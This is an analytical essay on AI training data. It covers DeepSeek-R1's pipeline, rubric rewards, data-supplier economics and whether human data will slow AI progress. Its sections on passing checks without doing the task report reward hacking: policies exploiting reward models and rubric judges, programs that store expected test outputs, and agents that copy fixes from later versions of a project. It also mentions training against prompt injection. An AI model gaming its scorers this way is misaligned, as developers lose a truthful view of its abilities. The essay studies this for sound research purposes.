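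The program scored about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps, each using 32 questions. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without human comparisons or human examples of reasoning.

People had still written many of the questions and answers, often for other purposes. The maths questions included exam and competition problems, and the bug-fixing tasks came from real software projects. Some programming contests had not published their tests, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs to generate tests. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to discard invalid tests, and kept the remaining tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

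R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through four further stages, starting again from the pretrained model:

1. **Imitating a few thousand examples.** Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style. A language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results.
2. **Reinforcement learning with automatic checks.** DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language.
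3. **Imitating about 800,000 examples.** About 600,000 were reasoning solutions written by the model from the second stage, filtered for correctness. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation, and partly came from DeepSeek-V3's training data. Annotators checked reasoning that a model had written for some of these tasks.
4. **Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks.** Automatic checks scored the reasoning tasks, and reward models scored the rest.

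DeepSeek used preferences only in the fourth stage, and they came from its own model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared 66,000 pairs of answers, judging each pair four times in random order. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on the results. It trained a second reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. It used these reward models for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that the model being trained could exploit them if training with them continued for longer.

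The fourth stage mostly improved chat. Scores on two chat tests rose from 62.1 to 87.6 (AlpacaEval 2) and from 75.6 to 92.3 (ArenaHard), while the score on AIME, a math test, rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. Models judge both chat tests, and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the 66,000 pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. The policy may therefore have partly learned what that kind of judge rewards.

### Written criteria

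DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. Most professional work is also hard to check, so developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. A model checks each answer against each criterion.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this on medical and scientific questions. The researchers, at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. The simplest version of the reward is a weighted average:

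$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might be to advise emergency care (essential, weight 1.0), ask about medication (important, 0.7) and explain possible causes (optional, 0.3). An answer that meets the first and third gets 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. In a second version, which worked better overall, the judge reads all the criteria and gives a single score.

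To find out how much the source of the criteria matters, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Its own opinion on a scale from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
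| Model-written criteria, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria, made from reference answers | 35.9% |

Model-written criteria worked about as well as the physicians' when the model had a reference answer. Criteria written without one did no better than giving the judge the reference answer, although the paper describes the gap as significant. Writing the criteria therefore seems easy to automate, and the valuable input is knowledge of what a good answer contains. That knowledge does not always come directly from people, since stronger models can write reference answers.

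Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *QUBRIC* that open-ended questions tend to produce vague grading criteria. Carelessly making the questions more specific can introduce invented details that no model can verify, so every answer fails and training receives no signal. Their method first has a stronger model list the key points of a good answer, then rewrites the question as a specific scenario based on those points. For example, "How should a company handle a data leak?" could become a question about a particular company, with facts that determine what it should do first.

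A small set of expert criteria can improve a model somewhat. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment with 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria. Training a small model on four fifths of the prompts raised its average score on the rest from 0.756 to 0.795. The experimenters also used the remaining prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the true gain may be smaller. Scores on the training prompts fell after the third of five passes, so repeating the same criteria did not keep helping.

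### How far human input stretches

Tests can save a lot of human time. Suppose an engineer spends an hour writing tests for a software bug, and an agent attempts the fix 1,000 times. The tests can score every attempt. If people compared the attempts in pairs instead, at an hour per comparison, they would need 500 hours to look at each attempt once.

A reward model extends human comparisons to new outputs too, but unlike an exact answer key, it becomes less reliable as the policy changes.

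The table shows how much scoring each unit of human input supported in the experiments above. The *RRC* figure uses the settings from the earlier example.

| Human input | What it scored |
|---|---|
| One human comparison | 1 pair |
| One principle in *Constitutional AI* | about 11,400 pairs |
| One human preference behind the *RRC* judge | about 190 AI judgments |
| One answer key in R1-Zero's training | about 26 attempts |
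| One list of criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* | 16 answers per pass |

The R1-Zero figure, which comes from 16 attempts per question and 1.6 passes through the data, is surprisingly low for a check that could score millions of attempts. But an answer key is only useful while the model gets the question right on some attempts and wrong on others. Once every attempt succeeds, the developer needs a harder question. Automatic checks therefore reduce the need for judgments but increase the need for new tasks of suitable difficulty that can be scored reliably.

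### Passing the check without doing the task

An automatic check rewards any answer that passes, however the model reached it. About 22,000 of DeepSeek's questions were multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the full reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time. A model can also reach the right number in a maths problem through faulty reasoning, and a check of the final answer would accept it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes researchers who added criteria to penalise such reasoning.

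Code tests have similar gaps. If a test suite checks only three inputs, a program can pass by storing the three expected outputs. Better tests reduce the problem, but someone has to anticipate the shortcuts or notice them during training.

Rubrics are easier to exploit because a model has to interpret them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied were rejected by all of three other, more capable models.

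With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. The judges often gave credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. They also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or for text on the right topic that lacked the required point. Both judges made these kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

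The exploitation also affected scores on HealthBench, an outside test. The medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end. This casts some doubt on the size of the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the models in the main comparison.

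A better judge did not solve every problem. Strong judges rated the trained model above the original when they had the criteria, but below it when they assessed overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, so the model could score well by writing more. But in the *Autorubric* experiment, answers became a third shorter as scores rose, so higher scores do not require longer answers.

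Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no outside judges. They gave the policy the criteria, had it write answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without seeing the criteria. This likelihood stopped rising at around the same time as the outside judges' scores stopped improving. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but not to find out what the criteria left out.

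People therefore still need to audit what the judges approve. They can delegate part of the audit to other models, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with three judges that matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other. But judges with the same weaknesses as the training judge will miss the errors those weaknesses cause.

### Does training on checkable tasks transfer?

If skills learned from maths and code carried over to everything else, developers would need few judgments of other work. DeepSeek-R1's second training stage gives some evidence on whether they do, because all its tasks had automatic checks. The table shows test scores before and after that stage.

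| Test | Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition maths | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot | code editing | 6.7 | 25.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | academic multiple choice | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 17.8 | 28.2 |
| IF-Eval | following instructions | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | chat | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| ArenaHard | chat | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The model improved a lot on maths, code and academic questions, which resembled its training tasks. It barely improved at following instructions, and its score rose on one chat test and fell on the other. The gain on factual questions may be a recovery from damage done in the first stage rather than transfer, because R1-Zero had already scored 30.3 on SimpleQA. The second stage may also have only restored the AIME score.

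In two other experiments, gains from training on tasks without exact answers carried over to tasks with them. In the *RRC* experiment, training a model on a judge's rewards for open-ended answers also raised its score on MATH-500, a maths test, from 38.8% to 48.6%. Gunjal and colleagues found that training on scientific criteria improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% relative to training on a judge's plain scores.

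Hou and colleagues rewarded individual reasoning steps, labelling each one automatically by having a model continue from it several times and checking how the continuations turned out. On the tasks they targeted, this worked better than labelling only the final answers, but it generalized poorly to other tasks. They advise producing such labels for every task a developer cares about.

*What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly says that the leading companies' models have recently improved a great deal at maths and competition programming, but that these gains seem not to transfer as well to other areas. This is the author's impression, without measurements to support it, and companies have since spent more than a year training models on other kinds of task.

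Transfer is probably strongest between tasks that require similar reasoning, and weaker where quality depends on taste, tact or knowledge of what a client wants. A developer that wants a good legal or medical assistant still needs some signal from law or medicine. Combining signals may help. The survey of rubrics cites an experiment in which automatic checks for questions with definite answers and criteria for open-ended ones worked better together than alone.

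Transfer does not solve the problem of slow checks either. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took so long, and it reported that the resulting model was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at such tasks. Companies have since made much more progress on software engineering, so slow checks were not a permanent barrier.

### How much human preference data remains

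There seems to be no public figure for the share of human preference data in the training of today's leading models. DeepSeek-R1's report is unusually detailed, but it describes one model from early 2025. A little under half of that model's reinforcement learning prompts concerned general helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek-V3 provided the preference labels for helpfulness, while people mainly wrote and checked examples. Human work may also have shaped DeepSeek-V3's judgments, so counting only new human labels could understate how much R1 relied on people.

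Some developers have kept paying for human comparisons. Meta did so for its AI characters, where no automatic test could identify the better reply. The need for human comparisons therefore depends heavily on the product.

For tasks with reliable automatic checks, human comparisons are unlikely to be the bottleneck, since R1-Zero improved greatly without any. For ordinary chat, AI judges can replace most new comparisons at a fraction of the cost. Human feedback is most likely to be a bottleneck for expert work with no answer key, where someone has to know what a good result looks like and notice when a model has only learned to satisfy the judge. A few experts can supply that knowledge for many thousands of attempts, if developers can find them and turn what they know into tasks, reference answers and criteria.

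## Has the shortage moved to experts and training environments?

AI companies used to buy mostly written answers and comparisons from people. Nathan Lambert's *Futures of the data foundry business model*, in Interconnects, describes the 2024 market, in which suppliers such as Scale AI sold example answers, preferences between answers, and evaluations of trained models. Demand for example answers was already falling among the leading developers, because their models were more reliable than people on all but the most specialised topics. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training on Meta's Llama models, said he would spend his whole data budget on preferences and RLHF rather than example answers.

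Basic example answers were fairly cheap in 2024, but a scientific report was extremely expensive, and a full dataset could cost more than $10 million. Developers had to book work in maths or coding weeks ahead, and comparisons arrived in weekly batches. Lambert took part in one such purchase at Hugging Face, where the team was not ready to use the data when it arrived and saw little improvement. He thought developers had probably wasted millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model.

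Companies still buy preference data, but they now also pay experts to demonstrate tasks, write scoring criteria and help build training environments. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) describes Project Mercury, in which OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. Outside suppliers recruited the bankers, who built one model a week, according to The Decoder's *Bloomberg: OpenAI trains AI to take on junior banking tasks*. A finished financial model can serve as an example for an agent to imitate or as a reference answer for scoring its attempts.

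### Building one environment

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment startups for a newsletter published by Epoch AI. Garrett Lord, who runs the supplier Handshake, gave an account of the early steps that appears in Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026). Together they suggest roughly this sequence:

1. An AI company notices that its agent fails at some kind of work, such as a task in the oil industry. The supplier finds someone who has done the job and asks what it involves. A petroleum engineer combines well data, old records and specialist software to decide what to do next, and little of this reasoning is on the public internet.
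2. Programmers build a copy of the workplace, with the files, software and tools that the agent will need. For office work, this might be an imitation of Excel with some raw sales data in it.
3. An expert writes tasks, each with an instruction and a scorer. The instruction might be to make a table of revenue by region, and the scorer compares the agent's table with a reference solution. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks.
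4. A second expert attempts the task without seeing the solution, to confirm that it is possible.
5. A model attempts the task many times, which shows how difficult it is.
6. The builders look for ways to score well without doing the work, fix the scorer, and test it again.

Experts spend most of their time describing the job, writing tasks and solutions, and attempting each other's tasks. According to SemiAnalysis, copying the software is ordinary engineering, and companies hire overseas developers to do it. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and strong prompting skills matter more for writing tasks than machine learning skills.

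Because a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails, several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that solves a task 2% of the time still has about a 27% chance (0.98⁶⁴) of failing all 64 attempts, and about an 8% chance of failing all 128. Developers therefore can't tell from a run of failures alone whether a task is hard or impossible, and the second expert's attempt helps show whether it can be solved. Developers may drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

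Testing the scorer takes many rounds. In a coding task, for example, an agent can cheat by finding the fix in a later version of the project if the builders forgot to remove that version. Interviewees consistently called resistance to such cheating the most important mark of quality. Testing may also need an expert, since a programmer may not notice that a plausible financial forecast is wrong.

### Prices and revenues

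Barber and Denain's prices date from around the start of 2026. The price of an ordinary comparison comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, discussed earlier.

| What people supply | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison of ordinary replies | $2–5 | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| A former banker's time | $150 an hour | El Chmouri |
| One task with its scorer | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
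| A copy of a website | about $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| A close copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |

If the supplier keeps a third of the price and pays the rest to experts at $150 an hour, the $200 to $2,000 price of a task pays for one to nine hours of expert work. A developer that wants a task exclusively pays four to five times as much as one that shares it with competitors.

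Suppliers' sales have grown very quickly. The table gives annualised revenue, which usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve.

| Supplier | Annualised revenue | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion | November 2026 |
| Handshake's AI business | about $1 billion | August 2026 |
| Micro1 | $500 million | August 2026 |
| Snorkel AI | over $350 million | September 2026 |

The Mercor figure comes from its chief executive, as reported in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Lord gave the Handshake figure on a podcast. The Micro1 figure comes from an unnamed source, via TechCrunch and Inc. Russia. The Snorkel figure comes from the company, as reported in CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*.

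A fast-growing company's annualised revenue is higher than its actual sales over the past year. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on Mercor's financial documents. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from foundation model developers, and paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Handshake pays experts 60–70% of its AI revenue and keeps about $300 million a year.

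Estimates of what AI companies spend are less certain. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. In Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, under contracts signed in 2025. The investor expects that spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still leave it well below $1 billion. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, OpenAI's internal forecasts put its purchases of training data at $500 million in one year and projected a decline. That fits poorly with the suppliers' growth, so the forecast may be out of date.

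The consultancy Slator's *Global Data-for-AI Market Expected to Soar to $21.5 Billion by 2031* (2026) estimates the whole market at $9.3 billion in 2026. Slator calls this figure indicative, and it includes licensed archives and software platforms as well as human work.

### Does human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argued that high-quality human data will become the bottleneck for AI progress if current trends continue. They added up the estimated 2024 revenue of major data suppliers, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They also estimated the compute cost of the final training runs of leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The suppliers' estimated revenue was about 3.1 times the estimated compute cost.

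The compute figure leaves out the cost of building data centres and all the research that came before the final runs, according to two footnotes. The research is a large omission because, according to Transformer, most of the compute that AI companies use for research and development goes into producing data and running internal experiments. If final runs take up less than about 32% of a company's research compute, counting the rest would reverse the comparison, even in 2024.

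The data figures have no matching exclusion. Suppliers' revenue includes trial batches, evaluation data, the purchases that Lambert thought developers wasted, and sales to customers whose models Zhu and Kang did not count.

Zhu and Kang also reported that data costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attributed the growth in data costs largely to Mercor, whose revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million. But Scale AI alone took in about $870 million in 2024, so Mercor's extra $99 million could not have raised the industry's total revenue anywhere near 88-fold. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' growth rates. Zhu and Kang did not expect such growth to continue.

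Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume that each human-made example costs $100. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of compute for reinforcement learning, so the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of compute, so its data would have cost 167 times as much as the compute. Neither compute figure includes pretraining the model that the researchers started from. MiniMax did not report what its data cost, and the $100 figure is for examples labelled by people, which cost more than examples generated by another model.

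However, data suppliers' revenue looks small next to projected training spending for 2026. OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and possibly $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. The four suppliers in the table above have combined annualised revenue of about $4.9 billion from all their customers, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI alone might spend on training in 2026. The true gap is smaller, because the table omits AI companies' own staff and large suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge AI. The comparison is also imprecise because some compute spending goes toward generating data. If the 20% guess mentioned earlier applied to OpenAI's $19 billion, that share would be $3.8 billion.

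Zhu and Kang are therefore probably right that expert data can easily cost more than compute when a developer adds a round of specialised training to an existing model. But this is a narrow case, and their estimate does not show that AI companies as a whole spend more on human data than on compute.

Total spending is also a poor guide to where extra money would help most. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during reinforcement learning. Buying a better task for $1,000 instead of a $500 one would raise the total cost from $2,900 to $3,400, or about 17%. If the cheaper task has a scorer that the agent can fool, most of the $2,900 is wasted. Spending more on better tasks could therefore be worthwhile even though compute is the larger expense.

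### Are experts scarce?

Peter McIntyre makes the clearest claim of scarcity. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments for several leading AI developers. Some of the environments train agents to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. The tasks have to contain realistic attacks, so the company needs skilled red-teamers, people who test systems by attacking them. McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He thinks top experts are similarly scarce in many other fields, and that companies that try to build environments too quickly will produce "slop". He also thinks recording experts at their ordinary work would not help much yet, because the recordings are too unstructured for current training methods.

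Project Mercury is weaker evidence of scarcity. OpenAI wanted bankers' knowledge, but suppliers could find more than 100 people who had it. Even if 100 bankers worked full time, they would earn about $31 million a year in total, or about 0.3% of what OpenAI expected to spend on training in 2025. The shortage of experts can vary by field, since finance has many more former employees than computer security has top attackers.

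Suppliers also gain from calling data scarce, since this justifies higher prices and attracts investors. Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, claimed in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He was announcing that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. His financial interest is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on a supplier's opinion, though the claim may still be true.

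Mercor's growth suggests that suppliers can find much more expert labour within months. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* put Mercor's annualised revenue at $2 billion in July 2026, up from $1 billion four months earlier, and it reached $3 billion by November. Unless pay rose sharply, experts must have been doing several times as much work for Mercor by then. Mercor's gross margin also rose, from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If experts were becoming harder to find, they would probably have demanded a larger share of revenue, although Mercor may have begun to sell more products that need less labour.

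Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees attributed the difficulty to supervision and quality control rather than a shortage of experts. One founder said that "finding the experts isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is. A researcher found it hard to recruit people who could oversee contractors' work, and worried that some have a language model do it. Another founder said that only the difficulty of producing more tasks of the required quality limited the company's revenue. Founders who sell environments have a reason to assure customers that they can find experts, just as McIntyre has a reason to emphasise how rare his are. But if supervision is the obstacle, hiring many more experts could lower the average quality of tasks.

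Some of the missing knowledge also belongs to companies. Foody distinguishes knowing how to do a task from knowing how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. A freelance accountant can do the task but often can't supply that company-specific knowledge. AI developers have partnered with software companies such as Benchling, Shopify and Stripe, which know their own products best. Other companies refuse access. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

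### Can models build the environments?

The Redwood Research essay *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* treated this as the crucial question in May 2025. Its author thought a shortage of useful environments was then limiting how much compute companies could put into reinforcement learning, but expected companies to catch up fairly soon. A shortage of labour could slow this kind of training if people build most environments by hand, but if models or simple programs generate them, developers can make more by spending more on compute.

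Models already do part of the work. According to CNA, experts at Snorkel devise scenarios, tasks and scoring criteria, while AI does much of the quality checking. Handshake is developing an automatic grader called Gandalf. Micro1 sells some data that models produce without people, such as descriptions of videos. DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated tests for coding problems, as described earlier. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees found quality control the hardest part, so automating it could relieve the shortage even if experts continued to write every task.

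Building a convincing copy of a workplace is harder than generating a maths problem with a known answer. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "everyone" has AI write buggy imitations of websites, and that many environments are useless as a result. Models have become much better at programming, so these bugs may not last. But if a model lacks information about how petroleum engineers make decisions, it may write a task that runs perfectly but rewards the wrong decision, and it may miss the mistake when it checks its own work.

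No one seems to have published figures on how many environments models write or repair without expert help. Alex Ratner, Snorkel's chief executive, expects all data of value to AI companies to involve some human input for the foreseeable future, and all of it to need automated methods too. His company sells a combination of the two, but his prediction matches what the suppliers say they do now.

### Feedback or expertise?

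In RLHF, people judge answers after a model has written them. An expert who helps build an environment decides in advance what counts as a good result, and the scorer applies that standard to every attempt. People still have to audit the scores, but this takes a small number of careful reviews rather than the hundreds of thousands of comparisons used in RLHF.

Companies therefore now mainly lack expertise, and people who can organise and check expert work. In Forethought's terms, they lack quality and coverage more than quantity. Maths tasks, for example, are plentiful and easy to produce, but one founder told Barber and Denain that training on them carries over less well to other skills. The case for a bottleneck is strongest in fields such as computer security, where few people can write a good task. It is weaker in fields such as banking, where suppliers have found experts for a tiny fraction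 of the cost of compute.

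## Would dependence on human data slow AI progress?

A shortage of human data delays a developer for as long as it takes to collect what is missing, and that depends heavily on how many people can supply it. Suppose a developer needs N items that take h hours of human work each, and has P qualified people who each work w hours a week. Collection then takes

$$T=\frac{N\,h}{P\,w}\ \text{weeks}$$

As an illustration, 1,000 annotators working 35 hours a week would need about two and a half weeks to complete a million short comparisons at five minutes each. They would need about six weeks for 100,000 agent trajectories at two hours each. If only 50 experts knew the work well enough, those trajectories would take them more than two years.

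The trajectories require 200,000 hours of work and the comparisons about 83,000, so the change of task makes the work take only 2.4 times as long, while cutting the pool from 1,000 people to 50 makes it take 20 times as long. A developer with a small pool can train more people to join it or find a way to use fewer trajectories. If a better training method could achieve the same result with 5,000 trajectories instead of 100,000, the 50 experts would finish in six weeks.

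The formula leaves out waiting time. If the developer collects data in five rounds and spends a month training and testing the model between rounds, the four gaps add four months no matter how many people it hires. Waiting for the results of long projects adds time too.

### The record since 2024

AI progress sped up when companies began to rely on training signals other than human preference labels. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The length of task that models can complete, as METR measures it, also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. If the supply of preference labels had tightly limited progress, the best models should have improved only about as fast as companies could collect more labels.

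Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Developers trained these models largely on verifiable rewards rather than human comparisons. Epoch AI later found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of training.

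Preference labels may never have limited progress much, or they may have limited it until developers could use verifiable rewards instead. In either case, a shortage of preference labels does not tightly limit the abilities that the index measures today.

The timing alone does not show that verifiable rewards caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's estimated turning point comes five months before the first reasoning models went on sale, although the estimate is imprecise and the data from before 2023 are especially uncertain. Companies were also buying more expert data and compute during this period. The gap between 14 and 6 points may partly reflect developers' priorities, since they had less reason to improve non-reasoning models once reasoning models did better.

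In another analysis, from April 2026, Epoch AI looked at four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The exception was WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems. This may be because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such problems. If so, the acceleration depended on having suitable tasks to train on, and a shortage of tasks could still slow progress in other areas.

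The newest figures come from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls that number very uncertain.

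METR also looked for obstacles to further progress and saw no evidence that limits on data would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence available, because METR could see internal records of how efficiently Anthropic's training uses data. But METR is not confident in the finding, since its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders also cannot check the finding, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

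The 1.9 figure includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, in spring 2026, and otherwise kept the same pace. METR adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Developers need human judgments least for those tasks. The record is therefore good evidence that dependence on human data has not stopped rapid progress on well-specified work, but weak evidence about work that only an expert can judge.

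### Forethought's case for a delay without a halt

Much of the dispute in 2026 concerns AI systems that do AI research. Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes those systems better researchers, and each round takes less time than the last, even though the number of chips grows slowly. If every round needs human data, the process could go only as fast as people produce that data.

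Forethought accepts that a shortage of data before such an explosion could significantly delay its start. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but little data on research taste, such as knowing which experiments are worth running. If skills learned in one training environment carry over poorly to others, developers may have to build environments for most parts of AI research or record researchers' screens as they work.

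An AI company has an advantage here because its own researchers do the work it wants to automate. It can see where its models fail and ask those researchers to write better tasks. But it carries out only a few of its largest training runs each year, so it has few examples of decisions that only a full-size run can test. METR's findings suggest that this shortage has not held Anthropic back so far. However, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, so the company has not yet had to do without human judgment.

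In Forethought's account, the explosion begins roughly when a company could make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to be a problem after that, because progress in software means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, and because researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. It does expect two other problems.

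The first is what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, the highest quality of data that a developer can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. A skilled undergraduate's demonstration of how to design an experiment is below the ceiling, and an expert's is close to it. Developers have improved their data by filtering out bad examples and paying for expert ones, but these methods can't raise it above the ceiling. To go further, AI systems would have to produce demonstrations better than any they have seen, for example by thinking about each one for a long time, which uses scarce compute.

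Experts already build training environments in which a model can learn to outperform them, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. This works for writing faster programs, since anyone can measure a program's speed. It is less clear that the approach works for research taste, where checking a judgment may take months of experiments.

The other problem is that techniques no human has written about are harder for models to learn. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code. When an AI system invents a replacement, no such material exists yet. One write-up in the next model's training data would not help much, since models need many varied examples to learn a concept well. AI systems could write those examples themselves, but this takes compute,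 and models often learn less well from such data than from human data. An AI system might therefore fall behind human researchers on the techniques it invents, even if it matches them on those it learned from human data.

Forethought replies that both problems make every stage of progress harder by roughly the same amount, so they do not prevent acceleration. Suppose that without a data shortage, three successive improvements would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, each two-thirds as long as the one before. The table shows the effect of a shortage that lengthens these times.

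| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| The delay factor grows by half at each step | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |

In the second row, progress is slower but still accelerates. In the third, the shortage multiplies the time by 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4, and the acceleration disappears. In general, if each step would otherwise take a fraction r of the previous step's time, progress accelerates only while the delay factor is multiplied by less than 1/r at each step. The argument therefore holds only if data problems are surmountable and don't get worse too quickly.

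Forethought argues that the delay should instead shrink once AI systems have learned to master unfamiliar techniques from a few examples, because the lack of human writing will then no longer matter. It would be surprised if the two problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long. Forethought also points out that data in many areas have been approaching the human-quality ceiling for some time. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the ceiling probably matters little.

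### Patel on what companies' spending reveals

Dwarkesh Patel thinks models will need expert data in every field, partly because AI companies are paying for environments that teach models particular tools, such as Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do. If they won't, he argues, AI that can do most human work is not close.

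Patel illustrates the problem with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn to tell the difference. Patel replies that it would not be worth building a new model for every small judgment in every laboratory, since laboratories prepare slides differently. People are useful because they pick up hundreds of such skills without anyone building a training programme for each one.

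The inference from spending is weaker than the example, because a company may teach its models Excel to serve customers who will pay for it now, even if it expects a better way of learning to make that work obsolete in two years. Patel considers a related objection, that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools but not for knowledge specific to one company, which he thinks most jobs require.

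He also doubts that automated researchers can solve the problem, because they would have to discover how to learn efficiently while lacking a child's ability to learn. A commenter on the essay answers that they would only have to speed up ordinary research. If people working without AI would need another 5 to 15 years, AI systems that write all the code and help analyse experiments might shorten this to one to three years. Researchers regularly build things that can do what they cannot, so lacking an ability does not by itself prevent an AI system from helping to create it.

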